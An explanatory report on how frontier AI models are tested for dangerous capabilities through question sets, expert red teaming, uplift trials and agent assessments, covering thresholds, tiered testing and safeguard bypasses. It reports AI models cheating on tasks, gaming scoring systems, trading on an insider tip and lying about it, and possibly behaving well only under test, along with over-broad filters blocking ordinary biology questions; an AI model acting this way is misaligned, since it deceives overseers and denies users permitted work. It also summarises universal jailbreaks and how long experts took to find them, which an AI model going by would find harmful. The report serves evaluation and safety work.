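# Red teaming, human uplift trials and agent assessments as early warning of AI risks

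## What early warning means and which tests provide it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models on enormous amounts of data rather than programming each ability by hand. A model that learns to explain chemistry or repair software may also learn enough to help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and its developers often discover this only after training. Government institutes, the companies themselves and independent research groups therefore test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) to find dangerous abilities before they cause harm.

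Red teaming, human uplift trials and agent assessments are meant to give early warning, meaning evidence that a dangerous capability is present or near, in time for someone to act on it. The British government used the phrase when it set up the first state body for such testing. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and said it expected better testing to serve as an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks.

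### Time to act

Early warning depends on the timing of four events: a dangerous capability appears during training, someone detects it, the developer releases the model or a thief copies it, and someone misuses the capability. The value of a test is the time it leaves between detection and the last two events.

Suppose testers find a dangerous ability in a newly trained model in April, the company plans to release the model in June, and the first serious misuse would come in September. The company has two months before release and five before harm. If engineers need three months to build a filter against that misuse, the company can still have it ready in time by delaying the release until July. If the testers had found the same ability in July, after a June release, the filter would not be ready until October, after the first misuse. And if the company had published the model's weights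 (the numbers that make up a trained model), a filter on its own service would not protect against misuse of copies running elsewhere.

Timing the tests is harder because a model can be stolen before its release, and the company can start using it internally well before the public sees it. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers start much sooner by testing smaller or older models before a big training run, trying to forecast what the new model will be able to do, and then testing it regularly during training. This can give warning before a capability appears, but not always, because some abilities emerge only at larger scale and show few signs in weaker models.

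Anthropic's Mythos model is a recent example of a developer acting after it detected a risk but before release. The company announced the model in April 2026 but did not make it public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

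Testers measure three different things, and a result about one of them is easily mistaken for a result about another.

Capability is what a model can do when someone makes a real effort to get it to perform. Tendency, usually called "propensity" in the literature, is what the model does of its own accord when it has the chance to misbehave. Safeguards are the training, filters and account controls meant to stop people from misusing the model. If a model refuses to answer a question about a toxin, the tester learns something about its safeguards but not whether it could answer correctly.

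The research group Apollo Research tested tendency in a demonstration that the British government showed at its 2023 summit. The researchers set up a language model as a trading agent for a fictional company, made it aware that insider trading is illegal, put it under pressure and had a "colleague" pass it an inside tip. The agent traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. Because this was one artificial scenario, the 70% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in real use. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK institute gave cyber tasks to five frontier models in 2026 and that all five cheated, most of them without admitting it when asked. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task, and found rates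 from 0.8% to 62.8% across models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

Early warning relies mostly on tests of capability, because safeguards can fail and a model's tendencies shift with the setting. Someone who steals the weights can remove many safeguards, and a model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only during the test. Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. By "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rule is deliberately cautious. Good safeguards and good behaviour can still justify releasing such a model, but only if the evidence for them is strong.

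### Four kinds of test

In February 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) named four techniques, and most evaluators still use some version of them.

**Automated question sets** test whether a model can answer expert questions in a dangerous field. A computer puts hundreds of questions to the model and marks the replies. The institute described these sets as broad but shallow, good for setting a baseline and for showing where to look harder. They also show trends, because testers can put the same questions to every new model. On 101 microbiology questions, the institute saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A newer set, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The data company Scale AI developed it with the US government's testing centre and ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which got about half the questions right,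 with the best at around 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale kept the questions private because models can learn the answers to a widely shared test, which inflates their scores.

**Red teaming** tests what a determined expert can get out of a model and whether that expert can get past its safeguards. People with relevant knowledge spend time with the model, follow up on its answers and try another approach when it refuses. Before the 2023 summit, the institute and the company Faculty AI tried to break the safeguards of the language models of the time. Basic prompting worked immediately for one task with both harmless and harmful uses, and more sophisticated techniques took only a couple of hours.

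**Human uplift trials** measure how much better people do a task with the model than with existing tools such as web search. *Our First Year*, the institute's review of its own work by Ilott and Leung, compares these studies to randomised controlled trials: novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a task, and researchers measure whether AI helps them. The method is valuable because of the comparison, which early work often lacked. In 2023 the institute and the security firm Trail of Bits concluded that language models might make a cyber-attack easier for a novice, for a limited number of tasks. But that conclusion rested on expert judgement, and nobody had measured how novices did without a model. In other early work the institute found that web search and language models often gave people much the same information. Unlike web search, the models could coach a user and troubleshoot,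 but they were wrong often enough that they might have left some novices worse off.

**Agent assessments** test what a model can complete by itself once it has tools. An AI agent is a model connected to software such as a web browser, so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal. In 2023, METR, an independent research group, told one such agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the test. It made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the result is dated, but the basic method of giving an agent a goal and seeing how far it gets without help is still useful.

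The table compares the four kinds of test. Its cost and time entries are rough rankings. For example, a large agent assessment can easily cost more than a small uplift trial.

| Method | Cost | Time | Realism | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | Low for each new model, once experts have written the questions | Hours | Low: there is no user and no task to finish | The model answers questions in this field better or worse than earlier models or human experts |
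| Red teaming | Moderate: suitable experts are scarce | Days to weeks | Medium: the requests are lifelike, but the testers may be more skilled than most attackers | An expert obtained this kind of help, or got past these safeguards |
| Human uplift trials | High: participants, a control group and supervision | Weeks to months | High for the user, lower for the task, which is usually a harmless stand-in | Access to AI raised these people's performance by this much over existing tools |
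| Agent assessments | Moderate to high: tasks, simulated systems and computing | Hours to weeks | Varies with how closely the test environment matches a real one | This model, with these tools, completed tasks of this difficulty without help |

The table shows a trade-off between speed and realism. An uplift trial comes closest to testing what people worry about, which is that a model could help someone do something they otherwise could not. It is also the slowest of the four, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results are in. A question set gives an answer the same day, but a high score doesn't show that someone could use the model to build a weapon. Evaluators therefore tend to run the quick tests on every model and keep the slow ones for models that look close to dangerous.

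### From a 2023 paper to the Bletchley summit

Shevlane and colleagues published their paper in May 2023. The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a number of non-profit groups. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release, to see whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. The paper added a plan for using the results of such tests. If the results were worrying, a developer should study the problem, change its training methods, train a smaller model, or delay or pause the run. Developers should also base release and security decisions on the results, and outsiders should be able to check them. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that, in a mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator.

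Six months later the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Several countries and the leading AI companies recognised at the summit that they should work together on testing the next generation of models, including for harmful capabilities. Britain also launched its institute there, and Jade Leung, who co-wrote the paper, became the institute's chief technology officer.

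The summit took up the testing but not the approval. The institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not designate any model as "safe". It can give a warning, but someone else, usually the company that built the model, has to act on it.

### Who does the testing

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025 and narrowed its remit. According to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, the institute would cover subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not bias or freedom of speech. The institute tested 16 models in its first year. In October 2026 the government gave it another £120 million, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. Reid (2026), in *UK vows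 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, described it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates cutting-edge models.

Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its current name in autumn 2026. It tests models before and after release under agreements with their developers. In May 2026, while still called CAISI, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers frequently gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure capability directly.

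The centre's position has since become less secure. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently become involved in supervising the centre's staff. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report of a plan to move three senior officials there. Being closer to the president might get warnings heard sooner, but it might also make unwelcome ones easier to suppress. While the centre is not publishing its research, outsiders have no good way to tell whether a warning has been suppressed.

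The companies do a large share of the testing themselves. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace this, because a developer's staff know how the model works and have deeper access to it than any outsider. But Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the UK institute, told The Star that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

Several independent groups work alongside them. METR focuses on what agents can do by themselves, especially abilities that could speed up AI research. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. SecureBio specialises in biology. Its *2025 in Review* covers question sets, methods for testing agents and a briefing for staff at the US centre. SecureBio researchers also took part in a study of how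 much AI helps novices with biology tasks. Gray Swan tests model behaviour and safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced on 24 October 2026, is not on this list because the announcement gives it no role in testing models. Evaluators will still have to find out what a new model can do. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit organisation with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments, which may shorten the time a country needs to respond to an outbreak.

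### Missed alarms and false alarms

Any of these bodies can be wrong in two ways. A missed alarm occurs when a model has a dangerous capability that the tests do not reveal. A false alarm occurs when testers report a danger that the model does not pose.

Even careful testing can result in missed alarms. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at some tasks. The model already had this ability, but earlier tests had understated it. When tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody takes precautions against it, and harm can follow. Shevlane and colleagues also worried about overtrust, where a clean result leads a company to release a risky model with more confidence than it would have had without a test.

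False alarms burden people who meant no harm. Patients wait longer for research, companies lose sales, and officials may take the next warning less seriously. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gives some idea of how precautions can burden researchers. Its filters blocked many ordinary biology questions at launch, and an update in August 2026 cut those mistaken blocks by about 85%, the Hindustan Times reported. The filters were too broad, but this was not a false alarm about capability, since Anthropic maintained that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A false alarm would burden the same researchers in the same way, with no danger to justify it.

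When to raise an alarm depends on how much worse a missed alarm would be than a false one. If a missed alarm would do 99 times as much harm, the alarm should be raised once the chance of real danger passes one in a hundred. Nobody knows this ratio for a biological attack or a large cyber-attack. Evaluators and companies can, however, control how much harm a false alarm does, because that depends on the response it triggers. Thin evidence is enough to justify another month of testing, while halting a training run or denying biologists a useful tool requires much more.

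## Planning the tests: risks, thresholds, access and time

A test result can only justify delaying a release or halting a training run if people agreed beforehand what it would mean. Otherwise, a company with a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad score. Evaluators therefore start with the harm they fear, describe who could cause it and how, and identify the steps where a model could help. They then choose harmless tasks that need the same skills, set a threshold, and decide which result would count as crossing it.

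### From a feared harm to a test

A risk model describes who could cause which harm, and by what steps. Not every harm gets one. OpenAI commits in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to tracking a danger closely only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path from AI to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be one that existing tools could not cause, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

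OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and AI that speeds up AI research. It moved nuclear weapons to a lower category, partly because nobody can fully study that risk outside a classified setting. This makes sense for a company that has to run the tests, but a large danger can then get a lower priority because it is hard to measure. Government institutes can fill some of the gap, since they can use secret information about weapons and the people who want them.

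In an invented example of a risk model, evaluators worry that a small criminal gang could shut down a hospital by locking its records and demanding a ransom. The gang has to get into the hospital's network, move to the machines that hold the records, lock the records and collect the money. Its members can already trick an employee into giving up a password, but none knows how to move through a large network unnoticed. An AI model that wrote better scam emails would change little for this gang, so the step to test is moving through the network, where a model could provide an ability the gang lacks.

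The checklist in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds two questions. The first is which human and physical obstacles would still stand in an attacker's way. A hospital may have backups, for example, which would limit the damage from a cyberattack however good the model is. The second is whether the same ability would help defenders, who could use the model to find the weak points in their network before an attacker does.

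Evaluators cannot test the gang's missing step on a real hospital, so they need a proxy task, a harmless task that requires the same skills. They might build a simulated network and ask the model to fetch a file from a machine deep inside it. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) gives advice on designing such tasks. If the feared attacker is inexperienced, the prompts should read like an inexperienced person's, and testers can take them from recordings of such people using a model. The tasks should also cover the whole risk model, because AISI found that a model's performance varied greatly from one area of cyber security to another.

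Experts also have to check that the proxy task resembles the real attack. If nobody is guarding the simulated network, the task is easier than the attack and may cause a false alarm. If the simulated machines are all up to date while real hospitals run old software, the task is too hard, and a low score will falsely reassure people.

### What the thresholds measure

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers specified precautions. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. At Critical, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

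| OpenAI threshold | What the model must be able to do | What a test can measure | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | How novices do on a proxy task with and without the model | How much help is "meaningful" |
| Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention | Whether an agent finishes a harmless laboratory workflow without help | Whether a new design would really be dangerous, since nobody can safely make it to find out |
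| High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | How often an agent completes a simulated attack | Which real targets the simulation resembles |
| Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal | How many working exploits an agent produces on copies of real software | How many systems count as "many" |

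OpenAI has been rewriting this framework since at least August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But the company still applied the Critical threshold to its Astra model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic also separates known weapons from new ones. Its CB-1 threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. The company applied CB-2 in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Novel weapons are harder to test for at either company, because testers can compare a model's advice about a known weapon with what experts already know, but they have no such reference for a weapon that doesn't exist.

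The easiest phrase in the table to measure is "without human intervention", because testers can count how often somebody had to step in. "Novice" is also workable, because OpenAI defines it as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and researchers can recruit such people. "Meaningful" is harder to apply, because OpenAI has published no number for how large an improvement must be. If 30% of novices finish a proxy task with the model and 20% finish it without, a trial can measure that difference well but can't settle whether ten percentage points are enough.

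Vague thresholds are common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. If a company can decide after the test what "severe" means, outsiders can't tell whether it kept its promise. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic, which has since replaced its policy, scored highest at 34%. The reviewers acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

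OpenAI does give a number for AI research. One sign of Critical ability is that a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is much easier to check, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. By the time anyone could confirm it, AI research would have been running at five times its 2024 speed for months, too late for an early warning. The company therefore pairs it with a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which may come sooner but is also vague.

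The choice of baseline matters as much as the number. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and concludes that Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability is immaterial. This is a reasonable way to judge whether one more release makes the world more dangerous, but it can hide a gradual rise. If five successive models each raise novices' success rate by four percentage points over the previous model, none of them looks important, but the total increase is 20 points. Stelling and colleagues had a similar worry about companies measuring their risk against competitors, since all of them could lower their standards together.

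### Fixing the result in advance

For its automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. A group of company leaders then reviews the results and either makes a recommendation or asks for deeper testing, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. The group also considers how sound the tests were, so the scores alone don't settle the decision. In the hospital example, the evaluators might agree that a model needs deeper testing if it retrieves the file in at least three of ten attempts.

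UK AISI writes much of its report before it receives the model, a practice it calls preregistration. Staff write down the risk model, tasks, comparison groups, scoring rules and headline claims they expect to make, and the institute's research directors and outside advisers review the draft. The institute does this mainly to save time, since a company may hand over the model only weeks before release. Preregistration also makes it harder to change the criteria once the scores are in.

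Even with preregistration, testers have a lot of freedom in choosing prompts and tool settings. They can't settle these until they have worked with the model, so AISI registers only the procedure for finding them. Adjusting the prompts on the test tasks could artificially raise the score, so AISI uses separate tasks for adjustment and for the final test.

The tests should also show how close a model is to the threshold. Suppose the simulated hospital attack has ten steps, and one model completes two of them while its successor completes eight. On a pass-or-fail test both score zero, so the next model's success comes as a surprise. Giving partial credit for each completed step would have shown the progress and where each model got stuck. However, a model that completes eight of the ten steps may be less than 80% of the way to the threshold, because the last two may be the hardest.

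OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes a recent test that gives partial credit. The test covers drug research, but the same scoring would work in a test for danger. The closer a model's prediction of a compound's properties is to the laboratory measurement, the more credit it earns. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit, GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0% and GPT-6.2 Astra 84.5%. Much of that difference might have been invisible if the test had accepted only exact answers.

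### Three tiers of testing

In 2024, AISI proposed three tiers of testing to decide which models get the slower tests. A worrying result at one tier triggers the next. The institute called the scheme a work in progress.

| Tier | What it includes | What triggers it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | Used first, to spot possible concerns quickly | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
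| 2, standard | Manual work to bring out the model's abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | Tier 1 suggests a relevant increase over the best earlier models | One to two weeks |
| 3, elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes an uplift trial | A large jump in ability, or concerning findings in Tier 2 | Several weeks |

DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026, could serve as a Tier 1 test. Experts put together questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. DualChem's questions are ambiguous, whereas earlier question sets mostly contained openly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of a question about making a protein, where the same process could yield a good or a bad material.

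The best models are about 67% accurate, so a new model could still score noticeably higher. The set also measures how readily models answer. Sehwag's team expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

An evaluator might decide in advance to send any model that scores above, say, 75% on DualChem to expert red teaming. A score of 76% would then be only a reason to examine the model more closely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes a similar caution about WMDP-Chem, an older set of chemistry questions on which models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, when guessing would give 25%. Its questions do not test whether a model would give dangerous help in a real conversation.

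Screening tests also become less useful over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in such biology tests no longer give evaluators useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. Replacing an outdated test is slow. Scale and the US government's testing centre announced their partnership in February 2025, 20 months before DualChem came out.

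The later tiers test only the models that the first tier flags, so a weak first screen can undermine all the later testing. In another invented example, evaluators screen 200 models, 20 of them dangerous, and the screen misses 20% of the dangerous ones. Those four models get no further testing, so even if Tiers 2 and 3 were perfect, they could find only the other 16. If each of those tiers also misses 10% of the dangerous models that reach it, the evaluators find about 13 of the 20 (20 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9).

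Making Tier 3 perfect would raise that total only to about 14. Lowering the screen's threshold so that it misses 5% of dangerous models instead of 20% would raise it to about 15 without a new test, but would also produce more false alarms. If the lower threshold flags another 36 harmless models, each would need one or two weeks of testing. In practice nobody knows how many dangerous models a screen misses, and AISI lists this among its open questions. Evaluators can only find out by running the longer tests on some models that passed the screen.

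### What evaluators need from the company

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for almost everything they test. UK AISI asks for both the version of a model the public will use and a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It also asks to be able to turn other safeguards on and off. Refusals can otherwise hide a model's ability, as SecureBio found when it tested a pre-release model on a protein design task. After the researchers corrected for refusals, the model did about as well as other frontier models, but it refused so often that they could not analyze its results much further.

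The institute also asks to fine-tune the model, which means giving it a little extra training on the subject of the test. An attacker with the weights can do the same, so OpenAI plans to include fine-tuning in its tests when it intends to release a model's weights. Evaluators also want to see the developer's internal results. If the company's own tests produced a much higher score on a similar task, the outside evaluators probably set something up badly.

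Companies may find it harder to agree not to log the test questions. An evaluator who sends questions to a model on the company's computers also gives them to the company. If the questions are then used in training, they may inflate the next model's score. A company that wants to look good could also train the model to refuse exactly those questions. But a developer that knows nothing about the test has little reason to trust a worrying result and can't easily fix the problem. When AISI wrote about this in 2024, it had not decided how much to share.

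The three tiers take at least six to eight weeks if run one after another, assuming "several weeks" means four. OpenAI's Astra shows how tight the schedule can be. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that by 10 August 2026 the company had said it could not rule out Critical cyber ability and would ask government agencies and independent groups to test the model before release. OpenAI announced its conclusion about three weeks later, on 1 September. Outsiders who started only in August could have finished the first two tiers by then, but probably not an uplift trial. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, although it isn't clear how similar the two would have to be.

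None of this access is guaranteed. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators when it judges that a model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Embedded testers could begin while a model is still in training, which would ease the shortage of time. But working inside the company doesn't by itself give them a helpful-only model or the right to publish what they find, and the company could still withdraw their access.

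## Running an expert red-teaming exercise

Once evaluators have a risk model, a threshold and access to the AI model, they can start a red-teaming exercise. Virologists, chemists or security specialists question the AI model for hours or days, and their expertise lets them notice when a fluent reply is wrong.

### Ability and safeguards

Evaluators use "red teaming" to mean either testing whether a model is capable of helping someone carry out an attack or testing whether the safeguards on the public product would stop an attacker from getting that help.

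Experts can best test what a model is able to do when its safeguards are off. Otherwise they spend much of their time trying to get past refusals, and a virologist, for example, usually doesn't know much about tricking language models. A session may then fail because the expert couldn't get past the refusals, even if the model has the ability being tested.

A test of an AI system's safeguards needs all of them switched on. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes a model (the trained network) from a system (the model together with its safety filters, user interface and setting). In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that persistent experts could get the model to give biological help it should have refused, but that a separate classifier (a program that checks conversations for dangerous content) caught the serious cases. It also reported that the final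 system blocked all the serious bypasses its testers had found and verified. Testing only the model would have revealed failures that users of the full product might never see.

| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| The expert gets accurate, dangerous help | The model has the ability | The model has the ability, and the safeguards failed at least once |
| The expert gets no such help | Some evidence that the model lacks the ability | Either the model lacks the ability or the safeguards worked |

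If a model fails a task with its safeguards on, evaluators can't always tell whether it lacked the ability or the safeguards held it back, so they ask for versions with and without them. OpenAI says that when the US government's testing centre probed GPT-5.5's cyber ability before release, the centre's experts used the launch version and switched to one with reduced refusals when it refused. According to OpenAI, they saw a marginal increase in ability over GPT-5.3-Codex. Switching only after a refusal saves time, but the log has to show which version gave each answer, or nobody can say afterwards what an ordinary user would have got.

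### Recruiting and briefing the experts

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model could help a criminal gang that can get into a hospital's network but can't move through it unnoticed. The evaluators recruit six penetration testers, people companies pay to break into their networks and report weaknesses.

These experts will ask better questions than the gang would and will correct some of the model's mistakes without noticing. Both can make the model look more useful to a novice than it is. The evaluators can ask the experts to use only the model's advice, but people can't really forget what they know. The problem is smaller when the feared attacker is also an expert, as in OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology.

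Independent experts are hard to find in such a small field. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who regularly probes chatbots for biological dangers, has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. An expert who hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to go easy on its model. Experts who have warned of a danger for years may also see it too readily in the model's replies. It helps to recruit people with different views of the risk and to have someone other than the questioner score the answers.

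Before the experts see the model, the evaluators check who they are and whom they work for, and usually ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The evaluators need to keep secret both the company's unreleased product and the record of any dangerous help the model gives. AISI divides its own staff into groups with named members and gives each group only the information it needs. It also gives each major company and each pre-release exercise its own code name.

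Organisers then brief the red team. In comments on draft US guidance, the advocacy group CDT (2024) recommended that developers include subject experts, teach red teams the common ways around safeguards and let them work in realistic deployment conditions. The last two recommendations suit a safeguard test. For a test of ability, the briefing should explain the risk model, the kind of attacker to imitate, how long to spend on each task and what is off limits, above all real networks and real people.

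The UK's AI Safety Institute also used its automated test results to point experts towards areas where a model looked strong. Those tests can miss a dangerous area, so it's worth leaving the experts a few hours to look wherever they like.

### Scenarios and open-ended goals

AISI uses two kinds of probing. In the first, scenario-based probing, the evaluators write down the steps of a particular crime and the expert tests how well the model helps with each. In the hospital exercise, one step might be to find the machine that holds the patient records, starting from an ordinary employee's account on the simulated network. Because every expert works on the same steps, the evaluators can compare models and see which steps each one fails at.

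In goal-based probing, the expert starts with a broad aim and sees how much the model can help achieve it. AISI's example is "make a lot of money". The hospital experts might start only with the aim of making the hospital pay, and the model might suggest a route through one of the hospital's suppliers that nobody had thought to write a scenario about.

An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release, a session he described in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The chatbot explained how to make a well-known pathogen resist treatment, then where and how to release it. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," Relman said. A list of laboratory steps would probably not have revealed the advice on releasing the pathogen.

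But goal-based sessions are hard to compare, because two experts can pursue the same goal in very different ways. It makes sense to run the scenarios first, with everyone following the same script, and the open-ended session last.

### Recording and scoring

The experts should save every prompt and reply, along with the model version, its settings, the tools it had and the time each attempt took. They should save the failures too. If the final report describes three alarming answers and leaves out 200 useless ones, readers will overestimate how often the model gives alarming answers.

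Scoring starts from a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. AISI's rubrics set out what makes an answer fully or partly correct. For the hospital scenarios, a reply might earn one point for being technically correct, one for including every essential step, one for fitting this network and one for being clear enough for the gang to follow. The evaluators write the rubric before the sessions, because an expert who has just had an unsettling conversation with a chatbot may mark it generously.

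A second expert then scores the same replies without seeing the first expert's marks. Suppose each of them labels 30 out of 100 replies as useful, and they agree on 80 of the 100. That sounds good, but two people handing out 30 "useful" labels at random would agree on about 58 (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

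The experts achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. They should discuss the 20 replies they disagreed on, and the evaluators may need to rewrite the rubric. If the experts still disagree, the report should give both scores, since an average would hide the disagreement.

High marks on a rubric don't guarantee that a plan would work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by the nonprofit SecureBio of whether models could evade biosecurity screening. A version of Astra without the usual refusals gave an answer that earned full credit on both of the rubric's criteria, which SecureBio had not seen before. Experts who then reviewed the answer raised concerns about its efficiency and reliability, and it remained uncertain whether the plan was practical.

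Expert scores also don't show how much a model would help someone. In the AI Safety Institute's 2023 work with Trail of Bits, experts divided a cyber-attack into small tasks, such as finding a weakness and getting data out, and scored a language model's performance on each task against an expert's. Without a control group, the scores could show only that a model came close to an expert on some task, and a novice with a search engine might have come close too.

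The exercise ends with a report to the developer, which should include the version the experts tested, which safeguards were on, how many people took part, how many hours they spent, and how often their attempts failed. If they got past the safeguards, the developer also needs the full details, sent over a secure channel, to reproduce and fix the problem. Someone then has to test the fix. UK AISI tried to do this for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but the version it received had a configuration problem, and according to OpenAI, the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

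### How well safeguards have held

In the earliest tests, in 2023, the AI Safety Institute and Faculty AI got past safeguards with methods that people with fairly little skill could use. Sometimes the testers didn't need a method, because the safeguards didn't react to a harmful request.

Two years later, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best safeguards had become much harder to bypass. The institute still found a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that works on many different harmful requests to the same model, in every system it had tested. The answers it obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

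In two tests concerning biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one system. For another system, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack.

The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The arithmetic is right, but the comparison covers only two systems in one of the best-defended subjects. The institute found that basic, widely available attacks worked on some other recent systems. Safeguards were usually weaker outside biology, and the institute saw much less progress on open-weight models.

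More capable models were not reliably safer either. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much work a company put into them.

Hours of expert effort are a useful measure, but they apply only to the person who finds the bypass. If that person shares it, the next attacker may need only minutes. But a real attacker who spends seven hours sending suspicious requests might lose their account before finding a bypass, if the company is watching. UK AISI adds that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

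Newer results are broadly similar. In 2026, UK AISI found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools. The model and the subject both differed from those in the seven-hour result, so the shorter time isn't evidence that safeguards had got weaker.

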